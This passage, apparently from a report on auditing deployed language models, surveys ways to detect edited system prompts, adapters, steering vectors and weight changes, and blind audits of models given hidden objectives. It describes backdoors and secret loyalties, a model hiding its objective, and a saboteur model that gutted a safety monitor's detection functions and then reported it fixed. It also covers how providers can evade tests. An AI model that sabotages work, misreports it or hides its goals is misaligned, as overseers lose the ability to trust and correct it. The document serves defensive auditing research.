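Token counts are an easier clue to check. Many services report how many input tokens they processed, and a customer who knows the model's official chat template can calculate how many there should have been. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and found that 44% departed from the official template. They examined nine endpoints more closely and found about one to 25 extra tokens at five of them. If someone at the developer added a dozen words above the bank's prompt, the reported count for an identical request would rise by a dozen or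 more. The count wouldn't reveal an edit that kept the number of tokens the same, or extra text that the provider didn't count.

### Testing for a declared system prompt

Some providers publish their system prompts, and a customer may want to know whether the published prompt is the one in use. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for a company that suspects someone has copied its prompt. A customer can use the same test to check a published prompt. The customer runs the model with that prompt, asks both this copy and the service the same questions, and compares the answers.

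*Don't Change My View* describes a test in which a small language model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tester averages the lists for each set of answers and measures how similar the two averages are. The tester then shuffles the answers to each question between the sets to see how much similarity to expect by chance. Because this test compares meaning, it suits a customer who cares more about slanted advice than changed wording.

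In the paper, Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for religious and political slants they had written into system prompts. They repeatedly asked five general questions on each subject. In the political tests, they told the model not to mention its beliefs, and the questions did not mention the conspiracy theory it was supposed to believe. They also added a slant to the long prompt xAI had published for Grok 4. In 650 comparisons with four models, the test missed 10 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms on 196 unaltered ones.

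These are the lowest error rates reported for detecting an added instruction. However, the edits gave the model a whole worldview, and the test questions were about the subject those edits affected. An instruction to favour the bank's own funds would probably leave answers about religion almost unchanged. The test can also flag trivial edits. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt can cause a detectable shift.

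In July 2025, this test would probably have shown that Grok's published prompt was incomplete. But the bot also searched the web and read the surrounding thread, and a tester would have needed to reproduce both to rule them out as the cause.

### Recomputing the answer token by token

Checking whether a service gives the same answers as a local copy of the model is unreliable, even with randomness turned off, because different chips and software round numbers differently, and one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this check with 100 questions and two open models. The services' outputs never exactly matched those of the local copies.

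Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, avoid this problem by checking one token at a time. A model gives every possible next token a score. In a common way of sampling, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a checker who has the model and the seed can reproduce it. The checker feeds the service's own answer through the trusted copy and, at each position, computes

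δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

Here ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature. The service chose the token t*, and the checker would have chosen t̂. δ is zero if the two tokens are the same, and small if rounding changed a close choice. A large δ means the service chose a token that the trusted copy would have been unlikely to pick. Averaging δ over many tokens gives the service's score.

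If the service is honest, over 98% of its tokens match those that a trusted copy of the model produces with the same random seed. Karvonen and colleagues detected weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. Subtler changes usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The provider has to accept a seed from the customer and use a known sampling method, except at temperature 0, where sampling is not random.

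In November 2025, the researchers audited five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using temperature 0. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each, which costs a dollar or two at typical prices. Two services scored close to what they advertised. The other three diverged more, and the researchers found by inspection that two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older chat template with an older system prompt. The researchers think this probably explains much of the divergence.

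That finding is the closest DiFR has come to being tested on an added instruction. An instruction the checker doesn't know about changes the scores at every position, so the method should be sensitive to it, but nobody has measured how sensitive. Outsiders can't use the method on closed models, because only the developer has the weights.

### Tracking token probabilities

A customer who worries about future changes needs a test cheap enough to run all the time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test and cites the three Grok incidents among the reasons for building it. The researchers send a service the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the reported probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly with server load, so the researchers average several readings and compare one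 period with another using a permutation test, which shuffles the readings between periods.

One query an hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for hourly sampling with Gao and colleagues' test. On 290 altered versions of five open models, tracking was also more accurate. It had an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the older test. (AUC is the chance that an altered model scores as more different than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

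All 290 alterations were to weights, so Chauvin and colleagues did not test whether the method reveals an edited system prompt. They expect it to, which is reasonable because the model reads the prompt before it responds to "x". Retraining with adapters was harder to detect than ordinary retraining. In one small model, an ordinary training step moved the weights about 3,000 times as much as a step with an adapter.

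Some methods for detecting changes to a hosted model need its token probabilities, but Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter reported them. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, presents a method that needs only the output text. It searches for inputs where two possible first tokens are almost tied, so that a slight change to the model can change which token comes first. The method performs about as well as those that need probabilities and costs one-thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

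The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Access needed | Queries and cost | Error rates | Tested on an added instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers and a trusted reference | 250 answers; under $1 | Missed about 23% of altered models (median), with 5% false alarms | Yes, alarm in 10 of 15 cases |
| Rank-based test | Text answers and a reference with token probabilities | One answer per question from the service, about 100 from the reference | 2 false alarms on 36 unchanged models | Yes, alarm in 8 of 15 cases |
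| LLMmap fingerprinting | Text answers | 8 queries in the original version | Built to ignore small changes | Yes, adapted version: alarm in 3 of 15 cases |
| Tool-choice test | Tool calls and a trusted reference | 1,000 queries; under $1 | No errors on 630 different pairs and 36 identical ones | Yes, alarm in 1 of 15 cases |
| Declared-prompt test | Text answers and the same model with the declared prompt | Five questions, asked repeatedly | Missed 10 of 454; 5 false alarms in 196 | Yes, these are the results |
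| DiFR | Weights, full instructions, and a shared seed or temperature 0 | 300 to 5,000 tokens; a few cents | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights | Not in a controlled test |
| Probability tracking | Token probabilities | One token an hour; $0.14 a year | AUC 0.915 | No |

### Legitimate updates

Providers change their models and software for ordinary reasons, and these changes can set off the same alarms as tampering. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and identified 37 suspected changes, roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected openly released models, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. None of the four confirmed a change, so the number of false alarms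 is unknown.

Frequent testing creates false alarms. A customer who tests an unchanged service every day at the 5% threshold should expect about 18 a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule, reporting a change only when the difference between two adjacent 24-hour periods was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule can miss small changes, and an alarm may come a day late.

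### Providers that recognise the test

A provider could also detect test queries and send them to the unaltered model. Hourly requests for a one-token reply to "x" are easy to spot, and so are questions from a published test. Some providers make testing harder, perhaps unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token queries there.

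The provider may instead alter only some of its answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced one in five answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model with answers from a compressed version, Gao and colleagues' test raised an alarm only about 5% of the time, no better than chance. Bigger differences between models are harder to hide this way. In Wang and colleagues' tests with OpenAI models, a provider had to use the genuine model for 40% to 50% of requests to escape detection. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses 16 models from ten families to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts.

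Fresh, private questions are the best defence. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 test scenarios. The small model passed on those scenarios but failed on 12 it had not seen. The bank could use real customer questions, with personal details removed, because a provider can't easily tell them from normal traffic.

The risk of an auditor being recognised depends on who made the change. A company that cheats its customers controls the software that routes requests, but a rogue employee who can only edit a system prompt usually doesn't, and so would find it difficult to recognise an auditor.

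### What an alarm or silence tells the customer

An alarm is evidence only that the service's answers differ from the reference. Suppose someone has tampered with one service in 100. A test that detects 77% of altered services and falsely flags 5% of the rest would raise an average of 5.72 alarms per 100 services, of which 0.77, or about one in seven, would be correct. Legitimate updates would trigger more alarms and reduce that share further.

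In this example, a test that finds no difference would lower the probability of tampering from 1% to about 0.24%. That is useful, but it assumes the test detects the insider's change as reliably as it detected compressed weights. If the change never affects the answers to the test questions, finding no difference is no evidence against tampering, as the theorem in the DIB-Bench study implies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which combined LLMmap with Gao and colleagues' test to check resellers, warns that a pass does not certify faithful service. Levin and colleagues designed their method with the same caution, so it reports "insufficient evidence" when it finds no difference.

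Finding no change is also evidence only about the product that the customer tested. A customer testing Grok through xAI's API could have seen no change on the day of the May 2025 edit, because the API and the reply bot on X can run with different instructions.

After an alarm, the customer should repeat the test with new questions, since a chance result is unlikely to recur. If the difference persists, token counts and the tool-choice test can help show whether the instructions or the model changed. The customer can then give the provider the date and the saved answers, and ask what it changed that day. A provider that keeps dated hashes can check within minutes. If the provider refuses to answer, the customer can't settle the question with more queries. Cai and colleagues consider signed evidence from the server's hardware a stronger method.

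## Comparing a model's internals with a trusted copy

Engineers at the developer, and anyone who runs an openly released model on their own servers, can examine the model itself as well as its answers. Model diffing means comparing the internals or behaviour of two versions of a model to find what changed. According to the reference entry *Model Diffing*, Anthropic's interpretability team popularised the term by analogy with the way programmers review an update by reading only the changes. An auditor diffing a deployed model has to check its weights and any adapters or steering vectors, which can be added without changing the weight files.

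### Adapters

A language model does much of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the most common kind of adapter, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A. For an input x, the model then computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 8, A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of an adapter as its rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. Here that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 added numbers, or about 0.4% of the size of W. An adapter for two such matrices in each of 32 layers would take up about 8 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a model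 with 8 billion weights.

Adding an adapter doesn't change the hash of the original weights, so an auditor has to look for it in the server's settings. vLLM, a program for serving models, lists each loaded adapter under its own name, beside the model it modifies. Each request specifies a name from this list, so a newly loaded adapter usually has no effect until someone changes the name the application requests. An auditor can check both the list and the name set in the application.

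Those two checks can miss a replaced adapter. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that an operator can allow adapters to be loaded while the server is running, and that a new adapter can then replace an old one under the same name. It warns against allowing runtime loading in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. To detect a replacement, the auditor needs the hash of the adapter the server has actually loaded.

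### Steering vectors

As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, known as activations. A steering vector v is a list of the same length that the runtime software adds to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If each token has 4,096 activations, the whole vector takes up about 16 kilobytes.

Golden Gate Claude, which Platformer contrasted with the Grok edit of May 2025, is the best-known example of a change to a model's internals. Anthropic let the public use this modified version of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours in May 2024. When someone asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that the change was made without a system prompt or further training.

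An auditor who copied the weight files to another computer and tested them there would find an ordinary model, because the software on the original server makes the change. Hashing that software and its settings would reveal the change, as would recording the activations on the live server and subtracting those of a clean copy given the same text. At the layer where the software adds the vector, the difference would be αv for every token, whatever the text. However, few auditors have that kind of access to a live server.

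### Comparing weights

As with the other parts of the system, a hash check shows whether the weights have changed but not what the change does. The next step is to subtract the old weights from the new ones:

ΔW = W_new − W_old

Subtracting the trusted copy's weights from the deployed model's shows which layers changed and by how much, but several billion differences don't reveal what the new model does differently. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the few directions in which a matrix has the most effect. An adapter needs no subtraction because its weight change, ΔW, is already given by the product BA, and an adapter of rank 8 has at most eight of these directions in each matrix.

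Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to build an alarm. They took the top 20 from each of two matrices per layer and recorded the range of how strongly the model's activations pointed along them during ordinary chats. Any input whose activations fell outside that range set off the alarm. They tested nine set-ups in which a secret trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. The alarm caught 93% to 100% of triggered uses the first time they occurred and flagged fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. But it can catch a trigger only when someone uses it, which may be long after the model is deployed.

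Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to find hidden behaviour before deployment. A script compared a small model's weights before and after further training and made a one-page list of the tokens that the change affected most. A language model then read the list and a short description of what the training was supposed to change. In the main test, the hidden behaviour made the model write code that contacted a different web address whenever a trigger appeared. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 altered models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

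When the brief said the company wanted the new address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47. This is useful because most changes to a model's weights are legitimate, and the auditor wants to find the ones nobody approved.

The method caught none of 48 altered adapters, although the same reviewer caught 41 of them when given the differences between the two models' output probabilities on six example tasks. It also missed all 12 models trained to change a single character of the address. Most of the tests used a model with 270 million weights, tiny by current standards. In a smaller trial on a model with a billion weights, the reviewer caught all 9 altered models and flagged none of 27 clean ones.

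### Comparing activity on the same text

An auditor can also run both models on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the difference often reveals what the finetuned model was finetuned on, even when the text is unrelated to that training.

They studied 33 altered models, built from seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained, using other researchers' methods, to hold false beliefs, such as wrong facts about baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had been altered to express a love of cats.

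The team ran each altered model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

δ̄ⱼ = average of (h_new,ⱼ − h_old,ⱼ)

The researchers then identified the words these averages most resembled. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". They also used the averages as steering vectors. When they added one to the altered model's activations, the model answered unrelated requests with text resembling its training data.

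To measure how much this helps an auditor, the team gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5 and let it ask both models five questions. Another model graded its conclusions against the true answer. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the altered models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. On details, 30% of the first agent's conclusions earned one of the top two grades, compared with 1% of the second's. When the first agent could ask no questions, it still identified the general purpose of the training for 82% of the models.

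If someone trained an adapter for the bank's assistant only on answers that favour the bank's funds, this method might well produce the word "fund" even when applied to a text about gardening.

### How much narrow training exaggerates the traces

Minder and colleagues raise the main objection to these numbers themselves. All the training examples for one of their models shared a subject, so the model could fit them better by keeping that subject active all the time. When the researchers removed the averaged difference from the activations of three altered models, all three did worse on their training data. Two did better on ordinary text, which suggests that the trace was a side effect of overfitting, or fitting the training examples too closely.

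Mixing ordinary web text into the training data made the traces much weaker, even at one part web text to ten parts training documents. With equal parts, the agent's average grade was at most 2 out of 5 in every setting. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The 91% figure therefore probably overstates how well an auditor would do on a normal product update, which combines many kinds of training.

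It may be a better guide to the traces a hurried insider would leave, because a small adapter trained for one purpose is narrow in the same way. In one of the three models the researchers tested, diluting the data a little removed the traces, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Minder and Dumas also worked on, describes a method that copes better with diluted data. It compares only the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. It goes through a large sample of ordinary text and counts how often each token is among those whose scores rose most. The most frequent tokens revealed the subject of the training more reliably than activation differences did, even when the training documents were mixed with twice as much ordinary text. On models with several hidden biases, a single run found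 words related to more than a third of them, so an auditor still has to find the rest in another way.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared the weight, activation and output methods on the same altered models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026). They built these from a model with 4 billion weights and gave each a hidden behaviour, such as steering its answers to a particular topic. In half of the 12 settings, they also trained the model to match the original on ordinary text. This pushed the words that revealed the hidden behaviour far down the lists produced by the activation and output methods. The best weight method was largely unaffected, and put a word naming the behaviour among its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. A different form of disguise defeated the weight methods but not the other two, so an auditor has good reason to compare both weights and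 activity.

These scores are better than an auditor would get, because the researchers knew which word to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of the weight methods ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model. Finding an odd word in the comparison therefore shows that the word played a part in training, but an auditor still has to test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

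### A shared dictionary of features

An average difference combines everything that changed, whereas a crosscoder is meant to separate the change into individual features, patterns of activity that ideally stand for one concept each. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in what they called a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

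A crosscoder is a small network that learns one dictionary of features for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and has to reconstruct both from a short list of active features. Each feature i has two vectors, dᵢ_old and dᵢ_new, which describe its contribution to the activations of each model. A feature that matters to only one model will have a long vector for that model and a very short one for the other. The usual measure is the old model's share of the total length:

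Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ_old‖ / (‖dᵢ_old‖ + ‖dᵢ_new‖)

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow training, treats a feature with R near 0.5 as shared and one with R near 1 as found only in the original model. If a feature has length 0.1 in the original and 1.9 in the new model, R is 0.05, and the auditor should look at the texts that activate it.

The auditor can then turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's answers change. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports such a test in a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. When they suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. They repeated the approach five times and found this feature each time.

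A crosscoder doesn't show where a feature came from. Qwen's developers may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or the model may have picked it up from its training data. At the bank, investigators who found a feature for promoting the bank's funds would still need the training logs to learn who added it.

A single comparison can also produce thousands of features that seem to belong to only one model, few of which are likely to matter. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that many of these features represent concepts both models share. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which the standard method finds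 too much in common between models whose activations differ substantially.

Published work on crosscoders still uses models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest model in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's article, had 20 billion weights, and each comparison used 100 million matched pairs of activations. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the method to frontier models. However, developers use other forms of model diffing on their products. According to the same paper, Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how far the model recognised that it was being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* was Anthropic's first to include evaluations of a model's internals.

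### A scanner for altered safety training

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), which checks whether a model still has the internal structure that safety training normally produces. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model.

The scanner shows the model pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. It finds the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups and measures the gap between their averages:

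separation = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / σ

Here σ is the typical spread within a group. A model passes if it scores above 3.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.67 after safety training and 0.69 in its raw form.

Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, tested 14 models with 1 billion to 9 billion weights. The table shows how many scored below the pass mark on harmful requests.

| Type of model | Tested | Flagged |
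|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat models | 7 | 1 |
| Raw models without safety training | 2 | 2 |
| Chat models edited to remove refusals | 2 | 1 |
| Models trained to be "uncensored" | 3 | 2 |

The scanner flagged five of the seven altered or untrained models and one of the seven ordinary ones. The ordinary model it flagged, a version of Mistral 7B, complied with 95% of harmful test requests. The flag correctly indicated weak safety training but was a false alarm for tampering.

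Messenger had set the pass mark using the same 14 models. When he recalculated the thresholds for each model from the other 13, the scanner classified 10 of the 14 (71%) correctly. The scores were also imprecise because each depended on only 16 pairs of requests. He recommends using the lower end of the margin of error, which would put four more ordinary chat models below the pass mark.

A second check compares the model with a stored record of a clean version. The model passes if the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, where 1 means identical, and the separation has changed by no more than 20%. Messenger reports that this check caught the edited version of Gemma 2 that had passed the first one. That result is doubtful, because the model should have passed by the stated limits. The similarity was 0.83, both on average across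 the layers and at the layer the scanner would normally use, and the separation had changed by about 15%.

Neither check caught an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 that complied with almost every harmful request. Messenger concludes that passing the checks doesn't show a model is safe, and recommends testing its behaviour as well. The scanner would also be of little use against the bank's insider, since a preference for certain funds needn't affect how the model responds to requests for help making bombs.

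Unlike a hash, the method tolerates compression. In an earlier test, compressing Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits per weight changed its scores by at most 4.4%. The stored record is only about 50 kilobytes, so a company could use it to check a compressed copy without keeping the full original at hand.

### When the trusted copy is altered or missing

Except for the scanner's first check, all these methods need an earlier copy that the auditor trusts. Suppose an insider makes a change T to the original weights W₀ before the company saves its reference copy. The company later trains the model further, which adds a legitimate change U. The comparison then gives

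(W₀ + T + U) − (W₀ + T) = U

If the trusted copy already contains the insider's change, the change cancels out because both models share it. Comparing activations has the same weakness, and a crosscoder would class the hidden behaviour as a shared feature. The auditor would learn only what had changed since the company saved the copy. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the original is clean, as does Bulut.

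If someone alters the reference copy but not the deployed model, the comparison shows a difference, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the deployed model was altered. A second reference copy from an independent source would show which one had changed.

The trusted copy can also be an older version of the model. For two of their models, Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison using the version from before chat training, and the agent identified the false facts about as well as it had in the first comparison. A company that suspects an employee could therefore use a version from before that person had access. An older copy will differ from the current model by more legitimate changes, though, and these could hide a fainter trace of tampering.

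The alarm is much less reliable without an earlier copy of the model. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried it using a model's own weights instead of the difference from an original, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) build a substitute for the missing trusted copy. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal activity but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. One suspect model responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans with quotations from Voldemort. On prompts from such fans, the difference between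 the models was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts, compared with about 4 on prompts that only resembled the trigger.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to find it among many other prompts. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed, and groups related to the hidden behaviour ranked far higher than expected by chance. They had deliberately included a few related groups because they expected any large collection to contain some. The method also fails if the public model has the same hidden behaviour, because the substitute would then reproduce it. A company can avoid these difficulties by storing a verified copy at release. Otherwise, it may have to audit the model with nothing to compare it to.

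## Blind audits of models trained with hidden objectives

Someone with access to a model's training can put a hidden objective into its weights. If the company has no clean copy of the model for comparison, auditors have to look for the objective by questioning the model, examining its internals or reading its training data. Researchers measure how well these methods work with blind audits, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and another group looks for it without knowing what it is.

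### Fixed triggers and secret loyalties

The simplest hidden objective is a backdoor in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. For example, an insider could train the bank's model to recommend one fund whenever a message contains a certain phrase.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) focuses on the most serious version, in which advanced AI systems help their principal seize power.

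In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) place backdoors and secret loyalties on a spectrum, according to how wide a range of circumstances activates the behaviour. A narrow loyalty shows only in a certain kind of situation. For example, a model secretly loyal to a director of the bank might favour the director's private company only when a customer talked about investing the proceeds of a house sale. Customers could say this in thousands of ways, so an auditor would have no single phrase to find.

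A model with a general loyalty would look for chances to help the director in every conversation and choose for itself how to help. An auditor would have many more opportunities to see it act, but each act could pass for an ordinary judgment. Researchers do not yet know whether current methods can produce such a model.

The paper on secret loyalties also mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This description matches Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions in July 2025, although there is no public evidence that anyone deliberately trained Grok to do this.

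### Anthropic's auditing games

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models have biases that lead them to score some answers highly for the wrong reasons. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to keep this objective secret. They then asked four teams of researchers to investigate it.

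*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a blind audit in which three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams examined the model's internal features, prompted it in unusual ways and looked through the data.

People who have played this game know the answer and can't play it again, so Anthropic built an AI agent to take their place. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were those for reading the model's internals and a search engine that finds training data by meaning.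 Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Asking a model about its objectives works badly. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questions never revealed the hidden objective in Anthropic's game under realistic conditions. Confessions aren't good evidence either. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an ordinary Llama model falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and related training, including by agreeing that it had learned to conceal its motives.

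*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a second game, which Anthropic played in January 2026 to test the audits it performs before releasing a model. The game used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were benign, and the other three sometimes sabotaged Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, and Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

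Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The agent's report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always recorded the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the agent summarised thousands of them, because all five models occasionally misbehaved in other ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

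These models were not trained to hide their sabotage. In one transcript, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return empty results, then said it was fixed. Anyone reading such a transcript can see the problem, but slanted advice about funds would be much harder to spot.

### AuditBench and its automated auditor

AuditBench turns the auditing game into a test that researchers can repeat. It contains 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the models flatter every user or promote themselves. Others show their hidden behaviour only in particular contexts. For example, one gives only praise to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

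The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model decides whether any of them is correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, or 896 audits per set.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary chat alone. The most useful additional tools get the model to produce text outside its usual role. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer. The table shows the effect of adding these and two other tools to ordinary chat.

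| Added tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, Anthropic's automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

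The helper was decisive because the agent used the tools poorly on its own. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Some tools also distracted the agent. For example, a model steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

User sampling worked especially well on the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. When one of these models wrote the user's side of a conversation, the users it produced said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one variant and 14 of 16 of another, but rarely did so with ordinary chat.

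Tools that read the model's internals helped on some models but never matched the best prompting tools overall. One such tool was a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder but on a single model, so it needs no clean copy. On a variant that argues against AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 audits to 8 of 16, because it showed features related to AI policy, so the agent knew what to ask about. Using prefilling with a helper, the agent found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 audits.

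Evidence from inside a model is of little use if the auditor can't interpret it. Some models in AuditBench cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of audits of the hardest, which had learned its behaviour from examples and had stronger training against confessing. On this hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool that works well on one type of test model may therefore be little help on another.

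These success rates are generous in one respect, because the agent could make ten guesses. Since every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, the rates also don't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to use their tools better as they become more capable.

If the bank's model promoted the bank's funds in most investment answers, an agent like this would probably notice, since it reliably found self-promotion through ordinary chat. If the model did so only for a rare type of customer, the audit's success would depend on whether a tool happened to bring up that type of customer.

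### What the auditor knows beforehand

Lamerton and Roger studied such a rare condition in May 2026. They built three models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and gave each a narrow secret loyalty. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would benefit a particular politician. Each model did this in about 70% of test conversations of this kind, but in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. Otherwise the models behaved like normal assistants.

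The researchers tried five black-box methods on each model. They asked it directly about its loyalty, supplied the start of its answer, supplied the start of its private notes, had it continue raw text, and had it write the user's side of the conversation. They used ten prompts per method and collected three answers to each prompt, for a total of 450 answers from the three models at each level of prior knowledge.

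| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | Also the situation that activates this one | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | The principal, but not the situation | 21 of 450 (4.7%) |
| 5 | Both the principal and the situation | Used only to confirm a known loyalty |

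Petri, which holds whole conversations with the model, did no better at the first three levels. Its scores for the altered models were close to those for ordinary ones.

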